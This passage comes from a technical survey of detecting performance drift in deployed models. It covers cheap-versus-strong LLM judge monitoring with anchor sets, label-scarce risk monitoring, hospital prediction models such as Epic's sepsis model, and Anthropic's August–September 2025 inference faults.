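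estimated quality = average cheap score on all replies + average of (strong score − cheap score) on the sample.

If the cheap judge's scores average 0.80 overall but are 0.10 higher than the strong judge's on the sampled replies, the estimate is 0.70. Because the sample is random, the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the cheap judge is, though a more accurate cheap judge makes it less noisy.

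The main test used HelpSteer2, a public collection of assistant replies with human ratings. Its five rubrics and six topics make 30 combinations, and the monitor runs a separate e-process for each. Each e-process tests whether the average strong score has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1. The permitted false alarm rate is 10% for all 30 together, so the alarm threshold for each is 300 instead of the 10 used for a single e-process.

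Li had the judges score 1,498 replies once, then replayed the stored scores as streams of 1,200 replies, with 60 runs per setting. A localized fault began after reply 300, and from then on every reply to a creative request came from a pool that the strong judge had rated low for helpfulness and the cheap judge had rated high. The table gives results for the milder of two faults. The pooled monitor used one e-process per rubric across all topics.

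| Share scored by strong judge | Missed by pooled monitor | Missed by per-topic monitor | Median delay, per-topic monitor (replies) | Cost, relative to strong judge on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 98% | 789 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | about 660 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 100% | 27% | about 585 | 0.43 |
| 100% | not tested | 2% | 327 | 1.00 |

The delays cover only runs that raised an alarm, so they make the low sampling rates look better than they were. None of these settings raised a false alarm.

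The pooled monitor probably failed because it averages scores across topics, a problem that sampling more traffic could not fix. If a topic has a sixth of the traffic, its scores have to fall by more than 0.30 before the pooled average falls by more than 0.05, the monitor's tolerance. At a sampling rate of 20%, the pooled monitor still missed the more severe fault in 68% of runs, compared with 12% for the per-topic monitor.

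The per-topic monitor's own misses have a simpler cause, which is that the strong judge scores too few creative replies. If the six topics were equally common, only about 150 creative replies would follow the change, and the strong judge would score about 30 of them in a 20% sample. Li writes that the detectors catch the fault at about a third of the full cost, but in the cheaper settings they missed it in between a quarter and nearly all of the runs.

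Li also tried adaptive sampling, which called the strong judge more often once an e-process had gained wealth. Starting from a 10% sampling rate, this missed 53% of the mild faults, about the same as the fixed 20% rate, at a slightly lower cost of 0.28. A rule that sampled more whenever the cheap scores approached their alarm level missed none, but only because it called the strong judge so often that the cost rose to about 0.88.

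### The anchor set

The monitor relies on the strong judge's scores, so Li adds a check on the judge, an *anchor set* of 200 human-rated replies chosen before monitoring starts. After every fifth reply in the stream, the current strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. A change in the product cannot affect these old replies, so if their average score changes, the judge must have changed.

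The quantity that the monitor tracks is the gap between the judge's score y and the human rating h, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2.

A second family of e-processes tests whether the average gap has moved from its starting value. Each rubric has two, one to detect the judge becoming stricter and one to detect it becoming more lenient. The judge does not have to agree with people at the start, since only a change in the gap counts. The human ratings cancel out of the average change because the same ratings are used before and after. They can still reduce noise, and they show whether a new judge is closer to human opinion than the old one.

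The monitor then attributes the alarm to either the judge or the system. If only the anchors raise an alarm, it attributes the alarm to the judge, and if only the main monitor does, to the system. If both raise alarms, it attributes them to the judge if the anchor alarm came first or came no more than W replies after the main alarm, and to the system otherwise. W is the *guard window*, a waiting period that gives slow anchors time to raise an alarm.

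Slow anchors can cause a wrong verdict, because a stricter judge also lowers the scores in the main monitor. When Li artificially lowered the strong judge's scores by 0.25, the verdict was correct in all 60 runs with the full anchor set. With 50 anchors and a check after every 20th reply, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of the 60 runs.

### Two real judge changes

Li also tested two changes using scores from real models. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient and changed average scores by −0.01 to +0.07, depending on the rubric. The other kept the model but told it to be strict and choose the lower score when in doubt, which lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.15.

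Li repeated everything without retuning on a second dataset, TL;DR, which contains 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts. On this dataset, the strict instructions lowered scores by 0.10 to 0.23. The next table compares three ways of monitoring the same anchor scores. Page-Hinkley is the detector from the previous section that adds up small deviations. Li set its alarm level using 60 extra streams without drift.

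| Dataset and method | False alarms without drift | Lenient judge detected (median delay) | Strict judge detected (median delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97% (498) | 97% (370) |
| HelpSteer2, rolling test | 75% | 73% (130) | 73% (138) |
| HelpSteer2, Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% (555) | 65% (530) |
| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83% (555) | 100% (205) |
| TL;DR, rolling test | 67% | 83% (168) | 83% (72) |
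| TL;DR, Page-Hinkley | 3% | 40% (550) | 100% (248) |

On HelpSteer2, 16 of the rolling test's 60 alarms came before the judge had changed, so the test is not as fast as it looks. On the same dataset, Page-Hinkley detected the lenient judge no more often than it raised false alarms. Li's headline figure for the e-process with the lenient judge is 60 out of 60, but the table gives 97%, probably because it leaves out two runs in which the alarm came too early.

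The monitor never attributed the lenient judge's effect to the system, but this is weak evidence because the main monitor looks only for falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. The harder test is the strict judge, which was introduced in 120 runs per dataset. In half of these, the product got worse at the same time. On HelpSteer2, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system alone in 29 runs with a guard window of 50 replies, 18 with a window of 150 and 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, the figures were 5, 1 and 0, because the larger shift in scores triggered the anchors sooner.

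The remaining 110 runs on HelpSteer2 count as correct, but 53 of them also contained a real decline in the product, which the verdict "judge" does not indicate. Li defends this choice by arguing that nobody can trust the main alarm once the judge has changed. An operator who receives this verdict therefore still has to check the product, for instance by scoring recent replies with the old judge if it is available.

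With 30% sampling and the full anchor set, the monitor cost about 0.64 times as much as running the strong judge on every reply. The cheap judge accounted for 0.125, the sample for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. These figures cover only the judges' calls, not the human ratings for the anchors. A version that cost 0.21 missed most declines in the product.

### Where the design could fail

The faults in the product were artificial. The mild fault drew on a pool of 21 replies, and the severe fault repeated a single reply. Li also chose replies that the cheap judge overrated, which makes the test hard for any method that relies on scores from a cheap judge. A fault that the cheap judge could detect would be easier to find, and one that degraded only some of the creative replies would be harder.

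The experiment replayed stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave the same anchor the same score, and the starting value of the gap was exact. A live judge may score the same reply differently on different days, which would add some error to the starting value. Every change in the experiment came after 300 replies. A fault that starts after a year of normal service could take much longer to detect if the size of the bets depends on the average of all past cases.

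The monitor knew the topics in advance, and the fault covered exactly one of them. A fault that affected long conversations on every topic would be diluted in all 30 topic averages. Even with known topics, the share of product faults detected ranged from 0% to 100% in a test of 28 combinations at 30% sampling. It was close to zero for the complexity and verbosity rubrics and for mathematics.

The anchors can also miss changes in the judge. They are pooled across topics, so a judge that became stricter only about computer code would barely move their average. And because the alarm tracks only averages, a new judge could rank replies quite differently without setting it off. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 changed by just 0.008, but the two judges gave the same score to only 70% of replies.

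Fixed anchors also cannot reveal the kind of judge drift that *PromptOps* describes. If users start asking about subjects on which the judge is unreliable, its scores for the old anchors stay the same. The monitor may then report the judge's mistakes as system failures, or report nothing if the judge's scores are too high. Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically in case standards change, but the new anchors would have to come from recent traffic to catch this problem.

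### Monitoring with few or no labels

Much of the recent work on monitoring with limited labels builds on Podkopaev and Ramdas. They argued that a monitor should ignore harmless changes in the inputs and remain valid under continuous checking. Their method computes an upper limit U for the normal error rate and a lower limit Lₜ for the average error rate since deployment, and raises an alarm when

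Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The lower limit holds at all times at once, so repeated checks do no harm. In a test on images of handwritten digits, blurring the digits did not harm the model enough for an alarm. Moving them did, although people would hardly notice the difference.

The method needs labels, though they may arrive late. Like the detector DDM, it averages over the whole history. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 cases and then doubles, the average takes another 10,000 cases to rise by five points. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses bets to monitor the current error rate instead.

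Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, kept the running average but reduced the number of labels needed. Their estimate resembles Li's, with a weight η that controls how much it relies on a second model's guesses at the correct answers:

estimated error = η · (apparent error on unlabelled cases) + (true error − η · apparent error) on labelled cases.

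The monitor learns η from past data, so it gives poor guesses little weight. In one test, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and harder questions began to appear at step 200. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions. The average error exceeded the permitted limit at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the labels, which is a modest gain for 15 times as many unlabelled questions. Better guesses led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest guessing model and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Most of the paper's experiments allowed a false alarm rate of 25%, which is too high for many services, and a stricter limit would lengthen all these delays.

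A monitor without any labels has to estimate errors from signals such as the model's uncertainty. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does this for models that keep adapting after deployment. Zhang and colleagues tested this method alongside their own monitor on increasingly noisy photographs. The error passed the limit at step 600, and their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, but the label-free one never did. The label-free method's guarantee also depends on assumptions about calibration that are hard to check without labels.

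Cao asked how long detection must take when labels are scarce. Suppose an operator can afford to label a share b of cases while the system is healthy, but may label every case once there is reason for suspicion. If the labels themselves are the only source of suspicion, the worst-case delay is at least roughly

ln(A) / h + 1/b,

where A is the alarm threshold and h measures how much evidence each labelled case provides on average. The second term is the wait for the next label. For a jump from 10% to 50% errors, h is 0.51, so with a threshold of one million and labels for 1% of cases, the delay is at least about 27 + 100 = 127 cases. An operator who kept labelling only 1% would need about 2,700.

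Inputs can be observed without labelling, so a change in them can start the intensive labelling sooner. Cao tested such a trigger on a model that predicts income from US census data. The trigger was trained on data from Californians, and the monitor then received data from other states, where the model made more errors. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test of 500 runs, each with up to 200,000 cases, in which the error rate rose while the inputs stayed the same. The combined method used past labels as well as inputs to decide when to label more.

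| Label budget | Delay with input trigger (cases) | Delay without it | Missed by input trigger, inputs unchanged | Missed by combined method, inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,063–2,030 | 3.4–3.6 times as long | 153 of 500 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1,131–2,118 | 5.7–5.9 times as long | 316 of 500 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 12–13 times as long | 458 of 500 | 4 |

The trigger also responds to harmless changes. Data from South Dakota and Washington, DC differed from the Californian data by about the same amount. The model's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota but fell to 14.9% in Washington, where the trigger still requested labels for more than 99.7% of cases. The budget limits label requests only during normal operation, so an operator with a fixed number of labels could use them all on a harmless change.

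## Records of predictive models in hospitals

Hospital records contain real drift, sometimes over a decade, but they don't show when it began or which slice it affected. Researchers know both when they inject the drift themselves. Hospitals record deaths, diagnoses and readmissions as part of normal care, so researchers can check old predictions against what happened. The same model often runs at many hospitals with different patients and routines. The stakes are also high, because patients can die when a model fails to give a warning.

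Like records of any live system, hospital records cannot be used to calculate a miss rate. Several things can also change at once. In early 2020, for example, patients with a new disease arrived at hospitals while many people with other complaints stayed away.

A model can perform poorly for reasons other than drift. It may transfer badly, working worse at a new hospital than where its makers tested it, or it may have been weak from the start. Only repeated measurements at the same place, made in the same way, can show drift.

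### Accuracy by race and sex

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) compared the overall performance of predictive models with their performance in separate groups of patients. They used records of 1,739,666 operations at facilities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. With data from 2013, they trained models to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They evaluated the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Doctors never saw the predictions, so the models could not influence the outcomes.

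Accuracy fell in all three models. For pneumonia, it fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, so a gap opened between them. For readmission, the racial gap stayed stable. Overall accuracy alone could not have distinguished these patterns.

Accuracy fell mostly because of false alarms. Pneumonia followed only about 2% of operations, so accuracy depended almost entirely on *specificity*, the share of patients without the complication whom the model correctly did not flag. In 2013, the pneumonia model's accuracy was 80.8% and its specificity 81.0%. The readmission model identified a growing share of readmissions as its accuracy fell. Its scores had probably drifted upwards past a fixed cut-off, like those of the bank's fraud model.

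The researchers also simulated maintenance by running the detector ADWIN on calibration errors for the whole population and recalibrating a model when the detector raised an alarm. They recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. The updates made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap between the two groups.

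The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three original models. Updating the models brought the gap back to near its initial size for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and had no effect on it for pneumonia. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so any update fitted to the whole population mainly fits men.

A gap between groups can also shrink because the model gets worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, which made the two groups more equal. Operators therefore need each group's figure as well as the difference.

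This study is good evidence of drift because the researchers applied the same kind of test to the same models for ten years, but it does not identify the causes. They also tested many trends without fully correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the smaller trends may be due to chance.

### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

A model can also get worse in a way that the usual performance measure does not cover. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for an emergency department in Perth, Australia, to predict whether patients would be admitted, using information available when they arrived. The team trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranked patients by their chance of admission,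 improved from 0.860 in the training years to an average of 0.875 afterwards.

A hospital would add up such a model's probabilities for the day to forecast how many beds it needs. The average daily error of this forecast rose from 0.04 beds in the training years to 7.42 beds. With roughly 200 patients a day, chance alone would make a single day's forecast wrong by about four beds, so the average could be 0.04 only if forecasts that are too high cancel those that are too low. An average of 7.42 suggests a lasting bias of about 3.6 percentage points per patient. AUC does not detect such a bias, because adding the same amount to every probability leaves the ranking unchanged.

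The comparison with the training years exaggerates the decline, since a model nearly always gets the totals right on the data used to fit it. On new data, the error ranged from 0.47 beds in the best quarter to 13.1 in the worst. Retraining every six months reduced the average to 4.02 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. Even with retraining, the error grew over the years, probably in part because each retraining used all earlier data, which gave recent changes little weight. This is also drift, but in a simulation rather than in a model that staff were using.

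In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) studied four models that one large healthcare organization used daily, each unchanged for 18 to 24 months. The table gives AUC and the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when the predicted risks differ between patients as much as the real risks do. A slope below 1 means the predicted differences are too large.

| System | AUC: before deployment, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before deployment, first six months, later |
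|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of inpatients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk estimates from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, AUC hardly changed in the first six months, but calibration worsened. Inputs such as recent vital signs and laboratory results were also missing more often when the models ran. Missing and late inputs tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in patient demographics did, and a hospital can count them without waiting for outcomes. The evidence comes from only one organization and does not include results for separate groups of patients.

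### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known poor result for a hospital model is weak evidence of drift. It concerns a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019.

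"External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The study covered less than a year and had no earlier Michigan figure for comparison, so it cannot show that the model had become worse. Its result differed from Epic's partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

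Other hospitals also got poor results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, with far larger differences between sites than chance would produce. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability may have come from doctors who already suspected an infection. The evidence therefore suggests that the model was weak from the start and that its performance varied between hospitals.

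Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while that of the old version, running silently alongside it, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The top of the old version's range suggests that age had not ruined it everywhere. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old version.

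The alert threshold that the new version needs also varies between hospitals. One health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and another at 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could fail badly. These figures also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alert that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 42% of all sepsis cases there, though a prediction may add little for patients who are already septic on arrival.

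The COVID-19 pandemic caused visible drift in a sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the pandemic. Davis and colleagues cite a 43% increase in alerts and the model's temporary shutdown. Hospitals can notice a jump like this without labels, but they cannot tell from the count alone how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because the new patients may also have been sicker.

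### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

Inputs can change greatly without affecting a model's average performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They found that the average AUC of a model that detects 14 findings, such as pneumonia, stayed stable through the first wave of COVID-19.

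A separate detector checked for changes in the data without using labels. It compressed each image into 512 numbers, combined these with the model's 14 outputs, and tested whether X-rays from different months came from the same distribution. It detected the arrival of COVID-19, but with a delay.

The study found drift in the inputs but no measured loss of performance. It is weak evidence about transfer to other hospitals, because the researchers had tuned the model on 10,000 X-rays from the same hospital group. The stable AUC is also only partly reassuring, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings and the AUC therefore doesn't measure whether the model was useful for patients with the new disease. Drift could also have affected the labels, which software produced from radiologists' reports.

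Averaging also hid some changes. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, scores averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more.

Kore and colleagues also describe how a hospital can miss a decline by checking an outdated sample. Suppose it reviews 90 alerts for men and 10 for women every month, matching its patient mix, and finds seven errors among the men and two among the women, for an overall error rate of 9%. If women later make up 90% of patients and each group's error rate stays the same, the true overall rate rises to about 19%, but the hospital will still measure 9% if it keeps sampling 90 men and 10 women.

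### Outcomes that treatment changes

All these comparisons depend on outcomes, which may arrive late. In the systems Kopanitsa studied, staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but a confirmed diagnosis could take two to eight weeks. Periodic reviews lengthen the wait. If a hospital reviews a 30-day outcome once a quarter, a fault that begins on the first day of the quarter can go unreviewed for about four months. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using a substitute, such as checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival at five days. This gives earlier warning but can miss a problem that affects only later deaths.

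Treatment can distort the outcomes used to evaluate a model. A hospital deploys a warning model so that staff can prevent the events it predicts. If they succeed, the patient stays well and a correct alarm looks false in the record. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* calls this a particularly difficult topic.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without the model. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table shows how three common measures change when treatment prevents some of the flagged cases. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases that the model flags, and *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who turn out to be cases. *Negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged patients who stay well.

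| | No cases prevented | Half of flagged cases prevented | Three quarters prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Measured negative predictive value | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The model is equally good in every column, but it looks worse as the treatment becomes more effective. Negative predictive value stays the same because the treatment doesn't affect unflagged patients.

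Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and positive predictive value about 65% too low. They propose a correction, which for positive predictive value amounts to

true value = measured value + (share of all patients whose event the model prevented) / (share of all patients flagged).

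In the middle column, this gives 0.20 + 0.04/0.20 = 0.40, the correct value. It is hard to know how many events the model prevented. The hospital has to estimate how well the treatment works by comparing treated with untreated patients, and no test can rule out hidden differences between them. It could instead get clean data by withholding predictions from randomly chosen patients, but this could put those patients at risk once staff rely on the model.

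Successful treatment could explain part of Kopanitsa's results. It prevents events among the patients with the highest predicted risks, which lowers the calibration slope. The slope fell most in the two systems that prompt staff to act, one through a list of patients for review and the other through live alerts. But those systems also had the largest increases in missing inputs, so the data cannot separate the effect of treatment from the effect of missing inputs.

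Prevention is a much less plausible explanation for the Epic sepsis model's low measured sensitivity. Treatment after an alert can prevent sepsis in flagged patients, but it doesn't change the 1,709 cases the model missed. For the model's true sensitivity to have been 80%, 6,836 of the 6,971 flagged stays would have had to be heading for sepsis.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In the test of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a body fluid culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt doctors to do both, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones, which is evidence against a large effect. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model, which could have influenced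 the earlier rates.

If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such models can harm patients and still rank them accurately by risk. Conversely, a fall in AUC after deployment can mean that the model is helping patients, in which case removing it would be a mistake.

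### The case for statistically valid monitoring

In their June 2025 position paper, Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual reviews with tests with known error rates. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their proposal covers predictive models but not language models.

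They recommend two tests of average performance. One is the test described earlier for a fall of more than an accepted amount. The other asks whether performance is now below a fixed minimum:

M(t₁) < τ_spec.

Hospitals need to test both whether a model's accuracy has declined and whether it meets a minimum standard. A model that is weak from the start, as Epic's seems to have been, can keep passing the first test because it never declines. The second test can miss a large loss of accuracy in a very good model, which may still be above the minimum.

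Neither test detects a loss in one group that a gain in another cancels out. To detect such a loss, Dolin and colleagues define a variable Z, which is 1 if a prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They test whether the joint distribution of Z and the patients' features X has changed. If accuracy in two equally large groups goes from 90% in each to 95% in one and 85% in the other, the average stays at 90%, but the joint distribution changes, so a test with enough data will detect the change.

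This sensitivity has a price, because

P(X, Z) = P(X) · P(Z | X),

and a change in either factor can set off the alarm. If a hospital admits more elderly patients and the model remains exactly as accurate for every kind of patient, P(X) changes and the test may go off. It also reacts to improvements, and it has no lower limit on how large a change has to be. SHIFT, the method described earlier, avoids these problems by testing the two factors separately and setting a smallest decline that matters.

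Dolin and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to find the affected group and what to do when labels are scarce. They define the affected group as the one, of at least a minimum size, on which the model's performance has fallen most. Hospitals could replace missing labels with substitutes such as billing codes, but these are imprecise and can drift too. The paper's tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, although patients often return. For example, the 1.74 million operations on veterans involved only 1.04 million people.

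For hospitals, the paper's most serious gap is the lack of a full causal analysis of changes in performance. A 5% false alarm rate applies to changes in the recorded outcomes, whatever caused them. In the example of the 1,000 patients, a valid test could correctly detect a fall in measured sensitivity from 80% to 67%, and a hospital might then switch off a model that was preventing 40 patients from deteriorating.

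### Harmless drift, tired staff and small hospitals

Tests for changes in a model's inputs can trigger alarms almost constantly. In the Perth data, the population stability index for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, so an alarm set at the customary limit of 0.2 would have been on for nearly all of the six years. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* therefore examines what has changed and what response is justified when monitoring signals disagree.

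Kore and colleagues propose using input alarms only as a reason to collect labels and check the model again. This saves money, but input alarms miss pure concept drift, so hospitals should also regularly label a small random sample.

Alert fatigue is a particular danger on hospital wards. Staff using Epic's second sepsis model would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, at the alert levels that Wong, Currey and colleagues tested. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

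Counting each hospital stay only once can hide the burden of false alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the same Epic model when each stay counts once, but 0.62 when every prediction counts. At the prediction level, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. If a hospital tests ten models in 20 groups of patients every quarter at the 5% level, it will get about 40 false alarms a year. Someone has to investigate each one, probably by reading patient records. Correcting for the number of tests would reduce the false alarms, but the hospital would then need more cases to detect a real decline.

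Small hospitals may have too few cases to detect drift. In the X-ray study, even with a sample of 4,000 images, the researchers detected an increase in male patients only when they had added 40% more men, and with a sample of 500 they never detected it. A large radiology department may collect 4,000 X-rays in days, while a small one may need months.

Rare outcomes make local degradation even harder to detect. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in a sepsis model's sensitivity from 60% to 40% in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. At the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, it needs about 37 sepsis cases from that group. If 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, as in the study of the second version of Epic's model, the hospital needs about 11,000 patient encounters to get those cases. The University of Michigan would see that many in about six weeks, but a hospital with 5,000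 encounters a year would need more than two years.

Even national data can be too sparse to track a model's performance in a small group. In the veterans' study, Native American and Alaska Native patients had fewer than 300 operations a quarter. At the average death rate, about three of these patients would have died each quarter, and Davis and colleagues did not analyze the group separately.

The four health systems that tested Epic's second model combined their results without exchanging patient records. But the model's accuracy and the right alert level differed so much among the four that a combined average could hide a failure at one of them.

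## What AI companies found when users reported worse answers

A company that runs a chatbot or a programming assistant seldom learns whether an answer was right, whereas hospitals usually find out eventually what happened to a patient. The company's earliest evidence of a fault is therefore often a rise in complaints. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI investigated several waves of complaints and published their findings. For most of the faults, they identified the software change responsible and the dates it was live, which researchers working from hospital records can rarely do.

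### Anthropic, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. The reports grew more frequent, and in late August the company began investigating. It found three separate faults, all in the infrastructure that runs the models.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. A fault can therefore be limited to one model on one kind of chip, leaving other users unaffected.

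The earliest fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a much longer *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through Amazon, where it peaked at 0.18%, or Google, where it peaked at under 0.0004%.

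Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. If, as in the earlier example, the wrong servers were right half the time and the others 90% of the time, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by 0.32 points, and an operator would need about 55,000 scored answers to detect the drop with 80% power. Misrouting 16% would lower it by 6.4 points, and about 160 answers would be enough. So the load-balancing change would have made the fault fairly easy to detect, but only for an operator who was scoring answers from live traffic at the time.

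The next fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a bad configuration to its TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers rolled the change back.

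The company had noticed part of this problem early. Simon Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice from Anthropic about 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1, which the company blamed on an update to the software that runs the model. The dates match those of the corrupted output. If it was the same fault, it continued to affect Sonnet 4 users for five days after the company had dealt with it for Opus.

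### How a repair exposed a compiler fault

The remaining fault affected how Claude picks *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic restricts the draw to the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold such as 99%.

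Suppose a model has written "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 95%, "a" 3% and "located" 1.5%. Together these make up 99.5%, so the software discards everything else and draws the next word from these three. If a fault removes "Paris" from the list, the software has to choose between "a" and "located". The sentence may still end correctly, for instance with "a city called Paris". Anthropic thinks such recoveries are one reason its tests missed the drop in quality.

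To build the list, the software finds the most probable tokens, an operation called *top-k*. Anthropic's models are so large that each one runs across tens of chips, and each chip holds only some of the probabilities. Sorting them exactly means moving a lot of data between chips, so the company used a faster, approximate top-k. It is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter.

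The problem began with rounding differences between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Claude's software calculates probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. The processor in a TPU works natively with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that should have identified the same most probable token used slightly different numbers.

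Rounding can remove the most probable token. Suppose its probability is 0.4012, which rounds to 0.4004 as a 16-bit number. If one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4012 and the next step keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least 0.4012, the second step discards the most probable token.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token on TPUs, even at a setting where it should always choose that token. They added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to the rounding mismatch, rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The new code went live on 25 or 26 August (the company gives both dates).

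But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. Nobody had known that the system depended on the workaround. The fault appeared only with certain models and batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that the chips process together, so the same prompt could work or fail depending on how many other requests were running. The fault could also appear or vanish when engineers switched on debugging tools.

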